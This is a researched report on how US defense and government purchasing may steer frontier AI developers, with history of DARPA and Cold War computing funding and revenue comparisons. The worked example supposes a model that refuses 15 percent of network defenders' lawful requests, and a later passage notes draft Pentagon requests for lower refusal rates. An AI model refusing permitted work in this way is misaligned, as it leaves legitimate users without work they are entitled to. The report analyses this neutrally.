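# Defense and government procurement as a demand signal shaping frontier AI capabilities

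## How governments buy AI and how a purchase can change what gets built

Governments buy AI models, and services that run on them, through their armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian departments. In the United States, the largest buyer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the executive branch has called the Department of War since 2025. Its suppliers now include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models.

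Sellers learn what to make next from what a buyer pays for, what it writes into its requirements and what it refuses to buy. This information is called a demand signal. People disagree about whether the signal from governments changes what frontier developers build, and about whether it pulls them toward skills that make AI safer or toward military ones. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of how governments buy AI, so those come first.

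### What the developers sell, and to whom

When OpenAI launched its government business in June 2025, it offered its most capable models with secure hosting, hands-on support, advance notice of coming products and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. Only the custom models clearly require OpenAI to build something different. The rest is the commercial product with different hosting and more support. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor that looked closely at 13 purchases, found that agencies often buy AI as a service, paying for access to a system that the vendor runs and keeps changing.

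The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025, it announced a deal that let each participating agency use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). In September 2026, GSA replaced this with discounted usage-based pricing. By then, according to OpenAI, more than a million government employees had access.

Intelligence agencies also buy AI, mostly without public disclosure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has a program under Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI effort. The researcher Jack Poulson reports in his newsletter that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023.

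The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts of 2025. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered its creation in December 2021 to succeed an earlier AI center, and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion, though supporters argued it would bring laboratory work closer to the battlefield.

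In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and on November 13 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office. The department said existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name does not reflect any new technology, but the change coincided with less disclosure, which leaves outsiders with less information about what the office asks of developers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the office's command and intelligence platform.

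### Ceilings, obligations and spending

News reports on government AI deals usually lead with the contract ceiling, the most that the contract may pay, which is a poor guide to what the company will receive. The Congressional Budget Office distinguishes three other amounts. Budget authority is the money that the law makes available to an agency. An obligation is a legally binding commitment, which the agency takes on when it signs a contract. An outlay is the payment itself.

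OpenAI's agreement with the CDAO, the first of four such awards in 2025, shows how far an award's stated value can exceed the money committed. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, or 1 percent. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the award with large, multiyear information technology contracts that guarantee only a small fraction of their headline value, but the later record shows little sign of that difference. In HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal entry for the award, total obligations were still $2.0 million on March 31, 2026. The end date had moved back a year, and the potential value had risen by one dollar. Other agreements may include money that this entry leaves out, especially for classified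 work, but the $200 million should not be read as income.

The gap between a contract's stated value and the money obligated is not always so wide. U.S. Cyber Command signed a smaller, lesser-known agreement with OpenAI for AI platform training in October 2025, and HigherGov lists all $3.5 million of it as obligated. Based on these two entries, the government has committed more money under this agreement than under the larger one.

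### The "other transaction"

All four of the 2025 awards used an unusual legal form, the "other transaction" agreement. This is a binding deal whose terms the two sides write themselves, outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. Halchin (2011), in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, could define it only by exclusion, as something other than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement, because no statute or regulation says what it is. Companies like these agreements because they can bargain over intellectual property, sign sooner and skip the special accounting systems that ordinary contracts can require. The agreements are also less transparent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists the rules on publication, competition and pricing that do not apply to them.

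Congress first gave this power to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in 1989, and later extended it to the whole department. By fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon was obligating over $18 billion a year this way, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), and about 90 percent of the money over the preceding four years went to prototypes. A prototype agreement has to meet one of four conditions. The easiest for an AI company to meet is that at least one participant is a "nontraditional" contractor, roughly a firm that does not normally work for the Pentagon.

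A company can sign a prototype agreement to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" and never alter a model, because the law counts a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" as a prototype. An unmodified chatbot that helps plan supply convoys could qualify. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) points out that executive orders now press officials to use these agreements for all kinds of commercial products, while the statutes still require research or a prototype. This gives officials some reason to describe an ordinary purchase as development.

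The other feature increases the government's influence. If the Pentagon awarded the prototype competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may give the same company the production work without a new competition. A $2 million prototype can therefore lead to a much larger contract, so a company may do more to meet the Pentagon's requirements than $2 million alone would justify.

### When a purchase steers

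A buyer steers a developer only if the developer builds something different from what it would have built without that buyer. The CDAO said in July 2025 that its awards would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. Developers did go on to build better agents, but banks, software firms and consumers wanted agents too, so a developer with no military customers would still have had strong reasons to build them.

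The argument that government purchasing steers frontier AI needs four premises:

1. The buyer matters to the seller.
2. The buyer wants something that other customers do not.
3. The request reaches the model, and software around the model does not meet it instead.
4. The thing requested is identifiable as safety-relevant or as military.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, the buyer may contribute too little revenue to matter. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million contract equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue OpenAI then reported. The amount obligated equals only 0.02 percent. A $1 subscription brings in almost no revenue, although it may win users who pay later.

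Much of what agencies ask for is help with summarizing, searching and drafting, as in any large office. Sometimes they get AI without asking for it. GAO describes a case in which GSA bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot because the vendor had added one. Federal policy since 2025 also tells agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible. That may well be sensible, but it leaves agencies less room to ask for something that no company yet sells.

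A government purchase may not change the underlying model. A military user who needs answers drawn from classified maps can get them from a search tool connected to an unchanged model. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's services affected results more than the quality of the underlying algorithms. The Pentagon also wants to be able to make changes itself. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an August 2025 guide that tells Pentagon contracting officers how to obtain the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems, with or without the original contractor. Changes that the Pentagon or another contractor makes to a delivered system do not change the developer's next model.

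Even if a government's request does change a model, nobody can call that influence good or bad without identifying the direction of the change. This can be hard because the same trait can serve different purposes. Skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Predictable behavior is a safety property, but it is also what a commander wants from a weapon.

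In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name differential technological development to the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace. The world goes through a less dangerous period if a vaccine platform comes before an easily made pathogen, or automatic software repair before automatic hacking. Policy should therefore speed up risk-reducing technology relative to dangerous technology. Government purchasing appeals to people who hold this view because it requires only a large customer that buys the right things, with no ban or new treaty. The same reasoning counts against government purchasing that prioritizes offensive weapons.

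### Six channels

The most obvious way a purchase influences a developer is through revenue, but the figures above suggest that revenue alone had little influence in 2025. Written requirements can have more influence per dollar, since a seller must meet them or lose the sale. They have the most influence when an agency writes a contract from scratch. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that, to meet a deadline, they had bought disaster-planning AI through an existing contract, and that the contract's terms gave them no way to require the vendor to test the product after the award.

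Shared data and tests can affect the model more directly. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four 2025 agreements let the Pentagon give the companies test datasets for military uses, along with briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The stated hope was for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is probably as direct a statement of intent to steer development as a contract would contain. It doesn't show that the models changed, because a developer that receives a test may train toward it or may only run it once and record the score.

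A purchase can also influence what gets built through embedded staff. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement places company engineers inside the military and allows them to deploy as far forward as combatant commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents show the companies "far more closely integrated" into Pentagon AI work than outsiders had understood. The clause covers helping government employees install and use the system. Engineers who spend months doing that will learn what frustrates users and probably bring some of that knowledge back to the company, but the clause does not show that it reaches the people who train the models.

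Concern for its reputation can push a company to keep government work or to limit it. Officials grade contractors at least once a year, and Trope argues that fear of a bad grade may have helped keep Google at work on Project Maven, an early contract to label objects in drone footage, after more than 3,000 of its employees asked it to stop. Google then declined to seek the follow-on work. Customers and staff can also punish a company for taking government work, which puts pressure on the terms of the sale. Palazzolo recounts in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* that after OpenAI signed its February 2026 agreement, employees objected in public and a wave of users deleted the ChatGPT app. Within days OpenAI had added contract language against domestic surveillance.

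Finally, a government can threaten to exclude a company. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms, and a federal judge overturned the designation that August. Unlike a lost sale, exclusion can make a company lose customers who were never party to the contract.

### Purchases, grants, prizes and rules

Governments can also influence technology through research grants, prizes and regulation, and developers respond differently to each. A research grant usually supports work the recipient proposed, and it gives the government mostly knowledge rather than a product it can use. A prize pays whoever reaches a set goal, so the entrants carry the risk of failure. Regulation binds every company it covers, while the terms of a purchase bind only a company that wants the sale. The government also normally uses what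 it buys, so its staff find out what breaks and learn things a regulator may not know.

Procurement can overlap with grants and regulation. A prototype agreement pays for development much as a grant does, and a threat to bar a company from all government business starts to resemble regulation without a statute.

### What economists know about demand and invention

By the 1970s, a series of studies seemed to have confirmed the old idea that demand drives invention. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reexamined those studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their conclusions invalid. The studies used "demand" to cover almost any influence on a project, whereas economists use it to mean what buyers will purchase at given prices. According to a summary of the paper, Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that some studies selected on the outcome they were trying to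 explain, some left out basic research, and some measured the spread of inventions rather than their origin. They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient, since nobody can buy what science does not yet make possible.

Chidamber and Kon (1993) found in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* that the evidence was still inconclusive on whether demand or technology drives innovation.

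The 1979 critique applies to AI with little change. Overlap between what the Pentagon said it wanted and what developers later released is weak evidence of influence. Almost every useful skill of a general model has some military use, so there would be many overlaps even if the Pentagon had no influence.

In the 1980s, the economist Eric von Hippel described lead users, who have a need months or years before the rest of the market and stand to gain enough from a solution that they help invent it. An army that wants a capable model to run on a network with no internet connection may be a lead user if hospitals and power companies later want the same thing. In that case, the purchase affects when the product appears more than whether it does. That can be enough for differential technological development, which aims to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

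In an advance market commitment, a buyer binds itself, before a product exists, to purchase a set amount at a set price if someone makes it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies already had suitable vaccines well along in development, so the money probably did more for factories and supply than for invention, though there is no comparison case to show what would have happened without it. An advance commitment is still a stronger demand signal than a contract ceiling, which limits what the buyer may pay without obliging it to pay.

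### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer earns $10 billion a year. A military agency offers it a contract with a $200 million ceiling and obligates $2 million at signing. The agency's network defenders say the commercial model refuses 15 percent of their lawful requests, and they want that cut to 2 percent. The developer can do this by fine-tuning, which means giving a copy of the finished model a short round of further training. This would cost $3 million, including tests and separate hosting, and no other customer would pay for it.

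The company guesses that the agency will really spend $20 million. It puts its chance of winning that work at 20 percent without the fine-tune and 80 percent with it, and it keeps half of each dollar as profit. The rule for a company that cares only about money is to comply when

Δp × m × V > C + L

where Δp is the gain in the chance of winning the work, m the profit margin, V the spending it expects, C the direct cost of the change and L the profit it would lose elsewhere. Here the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $6 million, and the right side is $3 million. The company makes the fine-tune. It would not have done so without this buyer, so the purchase has steered it.

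Now the agency wants the company to add far more satellite imagery and military planning material to the training data for its next model, which will cost $1 billion to train. The data and engineering cost $30 million. The new material also displaces code and business documents, so the company expects to lose 3 percent of the $4 billion in commercial profit the model would otherwise earn, or $120 million. Together, these amounts bring the right side to $150 million.

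| Spending the company expects | Expected profit from complying | Worth a $3 million fine-tune? | Worth a $150 million change to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the obligation) | $0.6 million | No | No |
| $20 million (its own guess) | $6 million | Yes | No |
| $200 million (the ceiling) | $60 million | Yes | No |
| $500 million | $150 million | Yes | Break-even |

A company that counts on only the money the government has obligated will not even adjust its model's refusals. Even if it expects to receive the contract's full ceiling, it will not change its training plan, mainly because doing so would sacrifice $150 million in commercial value. The billion-dollar cost of the training run matters less. If two training recipes looked equally good to commercial customers, a modest contract could be enough to make the company choose one over the other.

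The threat of exclusion gives a company another reason to comply. Suppose that refusing to alter its training carries a one-in-five chance of a ban that would cost the company $1 billion in profit from other customers. The expected loss is $200 million, and fear of it might lead the company to make changes it would never make for the contract alone.

The Intercept (2026) found documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". Both the Pentagon and OpenAI say that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. Even if the provision had been signed, it would have been hard to judge how dangerous it was, because a model that refuses less often is as useful to an analyst fixing a network vulnerability as to one looking for a vulnerability to exploit.

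## How Cold War and DARPA money directed computing and AI research

Government contracts bring frontier AI developers little revenue today, so early American computing is a better test of whether a government can steer its suppliers when it is a major customer. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, estimates that government provided about three-quarters of the computer field's funding before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s.

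In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ordered a supercomputer and required transistors in place of vacuum tubes, so companies had to design with transistors to bid. By comparison, AT&T did most of its research for civilian purposes, and its long-distance lines stayed analog through the 1950s, while military projects were already sending digital data over phone lines. This contrast alone is weak evidence of military influence, because telephone networks are slow to replace for other reasons too.

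### Chips for missiles and for Apollo

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The services were then funding other approaches. The Army spent $26 million on a program called Micromodule, the Navy funded thin-film circuits, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics". None of these led to the integrated circuit, but the military's spending showed inventors that there was a market for smaller electronics.

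Private buyers were skeptical of the new integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, left them out of its System/360 computers. In 1962, NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterward the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Figures in the online History of Computer Communications show the result, though those for the first three years are estimates.

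| Year | Federal purchases ($ millions) | All other purchases ($ millions) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases grew every year, but commercial purchases grew much faster, from $22 million in 1965 to $197 million in 1968. In five years, the government's share of the market fell from all of it to less than half.

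These totals do not separate Apollo from Minuteman. According to *1962*, a Computer History Museum article on the chips' first users, the Apollo computer used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each and was the largest single user until Minuteman overtook it in 1965. Apollo's chips therefore cost $4 million to $6 million. Federal buyers spent about $111 million on chips from 1962 through 1965, so most of that money probably came from Minuteman and other government systems.

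Chip prices fell quickly. According to a popular account reposted in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, MIT, buying chips for NASA, paid $1,000 each in its first order and $15 each in 1963, and the price was down to $1.58 by 1969. A forum post is weak evidence, and its 1963 price is below the museum's range, but nobody disputes that prices fell. Many chips in an early batch don't work, and the share that do rises with practice, so large orders at high prices paid for the learning that made later chips cheap. The government also wanted a second supplier for each product, which spread the know-how to more companies.

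Government purchasing steered the development of integrated circuits more than research funding did. It brought them into mass production before commercial customers were willing to pay for them, though it didn't produce the invention. Nobody knows how long mass production would otherwise have taken to begin, but IBM's decision on the System/360 suggests the delay could have been several years. The government was what von Hippel called a lead user, ahead of the rest of the market. Its purchases did little to keep the technology military. Companies mostly used what they had learned from making missile chips to design different ones for commercial customers.

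The government's influence did not last. By the mid-1970s, federal buyers took only about a tenth of all semiconductors. Chipmakers designed for their commercial customers, and the armed forces had trouble getting advanced chips that could withstand heat and radiation. In 1979 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program to develop its own. The program's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, more than twice what federal buyers spent on integrated circuits from 1962 through 1968, before adjusting for inflation. Intel refused to take part. By 1988, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting new circuit cards with the program's chips.

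### Licklider's office

AI researchers in the 1950s had no product to sell, so the government could influence them mainly by funding their work. Private money came first, when the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. Scientists from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped propose the workshop. The Air Force and Navy paid for some early programs, including one that proved theorems in logic. IBM then lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 argued against broad support for AI.

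In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office's first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, wanted people to work interactively with computers and argued that AI was a key to advanced command and control. According to the National Research Council, the agency provided most of the country's funding for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

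The office gave large multiyear grants to a few laboratories, above all at MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. It used no outside peer review, so a program manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. At MIT, Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at the same time, put about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, with few specific objectives. For 10 to 15 years, leading researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications.

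Licklider's office thus had great influence over how much AI research was done and where, but less over which questions researchers asked. Allen Newell, who built up the field at Carnegie, later wrote that nothing similar had been "in our wildest imaginings". Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, saying that the commercial AI of the 1990s, such as systems for detecting credit card fraud, would not have existed without sustained federal support. Waltz was an AI researcher and so not a neutral judge, but IBM's retreat supports the weaker claim that companies would not have paid for so many years of work with no product in sight.

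Research money could also influence manufacturers the way a purchase does. When MIT needed a new machine for Project MAC, IBM was unwilling to modify its computers, so MIT turned to General Electric. The project's early results convinced IBM and other manufacturers that they would have to pursue time-sharing, which divides a computer among several users, and by the mid-1970s almost every mainframe sold included it. This is one of the clearer cases of steering in the history of computing, because IBM had lost a sale over a specific feature and could see that other customers would soon want it.

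### Military relevance and the speech program

In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a clear relationship to a specific military function. Some program managers thought they could comply by rewriting project descriptions to emphasize applications, and the National Research Council believes they were often right. The amendment was short-lived, and the three main AI laboratories kept most of their money, but they had to write more reports and show more tangible results. Growth in the office's budget went to "exploratory development", which took more than half of the budget by the early 1970s, and much of the basic research moved to the National Science Foundation.

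Pressure also came from Britain, where the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical survey of AI in 1973. A Pentagon panel then raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt laboratories that had committed heavily to it. People close to these events disagree about what caused the shift. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran the DARPA office, said that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

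DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program, which ran from 1971 to 1976, was an early attempt to direct AI research with a numerical target. Lawrence Roberts, then head of the office that funded it, wanted a computer that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

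Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came closest to the program's goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the start, and researchers and officials argued over how to interpret the results. DARPA ended the program without the second five years. Some of its managers thought the program had failed, while Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. These views can all be partly right, because a research program can meet its technical goals without producing anything its sponsor can use.

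The program's most valuable result came from an approach that most speech researchers did not favor. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, ignored grammar and meaning and relied on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Harpy built on their work. The Bakers took the method to IBM and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems, which was selling the leading commercial speech-recognition program by the late 1990s. DARPA's money made this possible mainly because it had paid for several competing approaches.

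When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The annual evaluations drew in companies and universities from several countries, including some that had no DARPA contract. According to the National Research Council, every participant quickly adopted whatever worked best, which sped up progress but may have narrowed the range of ideas tried. The shared tests probably steered the content of speech research more than any statement of military need did, and they influenced companies that DARPA was not paying.

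### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who took over the office in 1979, had already shown that open-ended funding could have far-reaching effects. In 1978 he started a chip-design program that let university researchers propose much of its content, publish freely and work on things with only indirect military uses. The program supported the Stanford research that led to Sun Microsystems. DARPA then gave universities money to buy workstations, and these purchases made up 80 percent of Sun's sales in its first year.

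Kahn wanted to do something similar for AI on a much larger scale. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the idea to Congress and the armed forces, and he insisted on naming products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought this was somewhat futile because nobody could predict what the research would yield. Cooper prevailed, and DARPA's official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), set out three military applications: a vehicle that would drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

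DARPA chose these applications partly because they would "pull" the technology along. A vehicle that had to find its own way would need better machine vision, which would need faster computers. DARPA intended the three projects as a demand signal, although they were demonstrations rather than orders from the armed forces.

DARPA's attempt to advance AI by demanding specific applications failed. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the program's total cost from 1983 to 1993 at just over $1.0 billion and conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. (DARPA commissioned their history, then withdrew its funding, and they never got full access to the agency's records.) They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. The applications depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.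 When these fell short, Jack Schwartz, a later head of the office, moved money toward work that was going better. DARPA never got the working vehicle or pilot's assistant that Cooper had wanted.

Much of the effort went instead into high-performance computing, very fast machines for scientific and other large problems. Speech recognition also continued to improve. Carnegie Mellon put a research vehicle called NavLab III on the road, but it used a laptop that Strategic Computing had not produced.

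The government was still the main funder, and its requests were specific and clearly military. But the technology was missing, and Mowery and Rosenberg had argued that demand alone cannot produce it. Integrated circuits already worked when the Air Force ordered them for Minuteman, whereas in 1983 nobody knew how to build a reliable pilot's assistant.

The three applications did affect the budget. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share rose from 58 to 69 percent. Spending on basic research still almost doubled, from $44 million to $86 million. It might have grown faster without the military projects, but it is at least as likely that the projects helped persuade Congress to fund all of the research.

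Several companies sold expensive computers specialized for LISP, a programming language popular in AI, and their market depended heavily on Strategic Computing. That market collapsed when cheaper workstations became good enough, especially those from Sun, which DARPA had also helped to build up.

DARPA's best-known success with AI in this period was DART, a planning system that helped organize the movement of troops and equipment during the Gulf crisis and war of 1990–91. A former director of the agency reportedly said that DART "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". This is a third-hand claim, which the National Research Council takes from a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that paraphrased the director. The council gives no calculation to support it, and both the director and the association had reason to want AI research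 to look like a good investment. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that the research was worth the money, not that military needs directed it. DART was used almost three decades after Licklider's office opened, and the investment it supposedly justified includes all the years of open-ended grants.

### Whose aims did the money serve?

Historians disagree about whether military money changed the content of computing and AI research or mostly paid for what researchers already wanted to do. Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) argues that Cold War ideas about centralized command and control shaped what people built computers to do, and that engineers and officers gradually drew each other toward common goals.

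The opposing view relies heavily on what researchers and program managers said later. Licklider's office justified Project MAC to the military as a command-and-control program, but he explained his own motives by saying, "I wanted interactive computing, I wanted time-sharing." Norman Taylor, an engineer on the Air Force's air-defense computers, recalled that his group built a very large memory with a pocket of research money, without asking the steering committee. People may exaggerate their independence in retrospect, especially if the sponsor was unpopular, but the loose terms of the early grants fit these accounts.

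Whirlwind, the computer that Taylor's group worked on, gives some support to both sides. The Navy started the project in 1944 to get a flight simulator. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer in charge, turned it into a general-purpose digital computer, which was much more expensive, and the Navy planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 for 1951. The Air Force stepped in with funding because it needed a fast computer to track Soviet bombers. Whirlwind became the basis of an air-defense network called SAGE, which earned IBM more than $500 million. The magnetic-core memory that Forrester's team developed became the industry standard until the 1970s.

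Forrester was pursuing his own aim under a military label, as the second group of historians would expect, but the project survived only because his aim came to match a military need. This suggests that military funding often worked by selection, with researchers coming up with the ideas and the armed forces having a lot of say over which ones grew. If so, researchers could feel free while the field moved toward what the Pentagon valued.

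In Roland and Shiman's account of Strategic Computing, DARPA's managers could fund some lines of research and withhold money from others, but they could not make the technology develop as they wanted. Roland and Shiman conclude that, despite everything the managers did, the technology itself seems to have determined the course of events.

The dispute continues over more recent funding. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman searched 7,187 documents from Pentagon grant solicitations issued between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. They describe a "mutual enlistment", in which the Pentagon adopts the research community's interests and researchers learn to frame their problems in military terms. One fellowship call defines basic research as research with no specific application in mind, but also requires a connection to long-term national security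 needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggests the work could help aim field artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about the purpose of their work.

This is good evidence of what officials hoped to get but weaker evidence of what researchers did with the money, since applicants have been adding military language to their proposals since at least the Mansfield Amendment. Widder and colleagues present their readings as indicative and say that studying the awarded contracts would deepen the work. They also report that Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. A university that dependent on one sponsor would find it hard to ignore what the sponsor asks for, even if much of the military language is a formality.

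Better evidence comes from cases where research changed after the sponsor changed its behavior. Robotics laboratories suffered after DARPA moved its money elsewhere in the 1970s. Speech researchers converged on the same methods once DARPA began to score them on the same tests. A study by Gururaja and others, cited by Widder and colleagues, found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to benchmarks changed the course and culture of language-processing research more broadly.

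## How large government spending is beside commercial revenue

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier AI developers are tiny compared with what businesses and consumers pay the same companies, and the gap has widened since the Pentagon signed them. No frontier AI developer depends on the government nearly as much as the integrated circuit market did in 1962, when federal agencies bought every circuit sold.

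### The 2025 contracts and company revenue

Each of the four agreements has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune. That yearly average is 0.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue, or about 18 hours of revenue. The $2 million that the Pentagon had obligated by March 2026 equals about 20 minutes of revenue.

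On the same yearly basis, the figure was 1 percent when the Pentagon signed the contract in June 2025. It has fallen by four-fifths in under 18 months because OpenAI's other business grew.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was higher still, at about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualized figures can overstate a fast-growing company's yearly sales, but using actual sales barely changes the comparison. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026), and at that pace $100 million a year would be 0.15 percent of the total.

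Government agency contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its planned stock offering, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The company's five largest customers account for about 25 percent, according to the research firm Sacra. The government's share might be higher if President Trump had not ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. The figure may also leave out sales that reach the government through other contractors. Even so, the government's share would have to grow many times over before an agency mattered as much as a large corporate customer.

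Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so $100 million a year from the contract would be about 0.03 percent of that.

xAI may be an exception, because it belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, as Deccan Chronicle notes. It is also the youngest company among the top 40 government contractors by defense revenue, according to Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice. xAI might therefore agree to a Pentagon request that would lose it money, in order to protect SpaceX's satellite contracts. That is speculation, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to protect.

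### Counting federal AI contracts

The four agreements are a small part of what the government spends on AI. In a Brookings Institution report, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted contracts across the federal government and compared the results with those of two earlier rounds of the same research.

| Round | Contracts starting | New contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Pentagon share of potential value |
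|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

The $7.2 billion covers about two and a half years, or roughly $2.9 billion a year. If OpenAI received all of it, its annual revenue would rise by less than 6 percent.

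Denford and colleagues found the contracts by searching their descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This method is easy to repeat, but it misses AI included in other products, like the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software, and it can count the full value of a large contract in which AI is a minor part. Toh and Ayoub point out that defense agencies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. They also explain that budget lines are no better, since the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomous systems in 2026, for example, covers much more than the AI inside them.

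The $91.8 billion is a much worse guide to spending than the $7.2 billion. Most of it comes from contracts under which the government sets a price with each order, so much of the money may never be spent. In 2021, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to about $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. In 2022, the Pentagon signed a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and by March 2026 it had awarded about $1 billion of that.

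Agencies are committing more money, but the potential value of their contracts has grown much faster. It was 1.4 times the amount obligated in the 2022 round and almost 13 times in the 2026 round.

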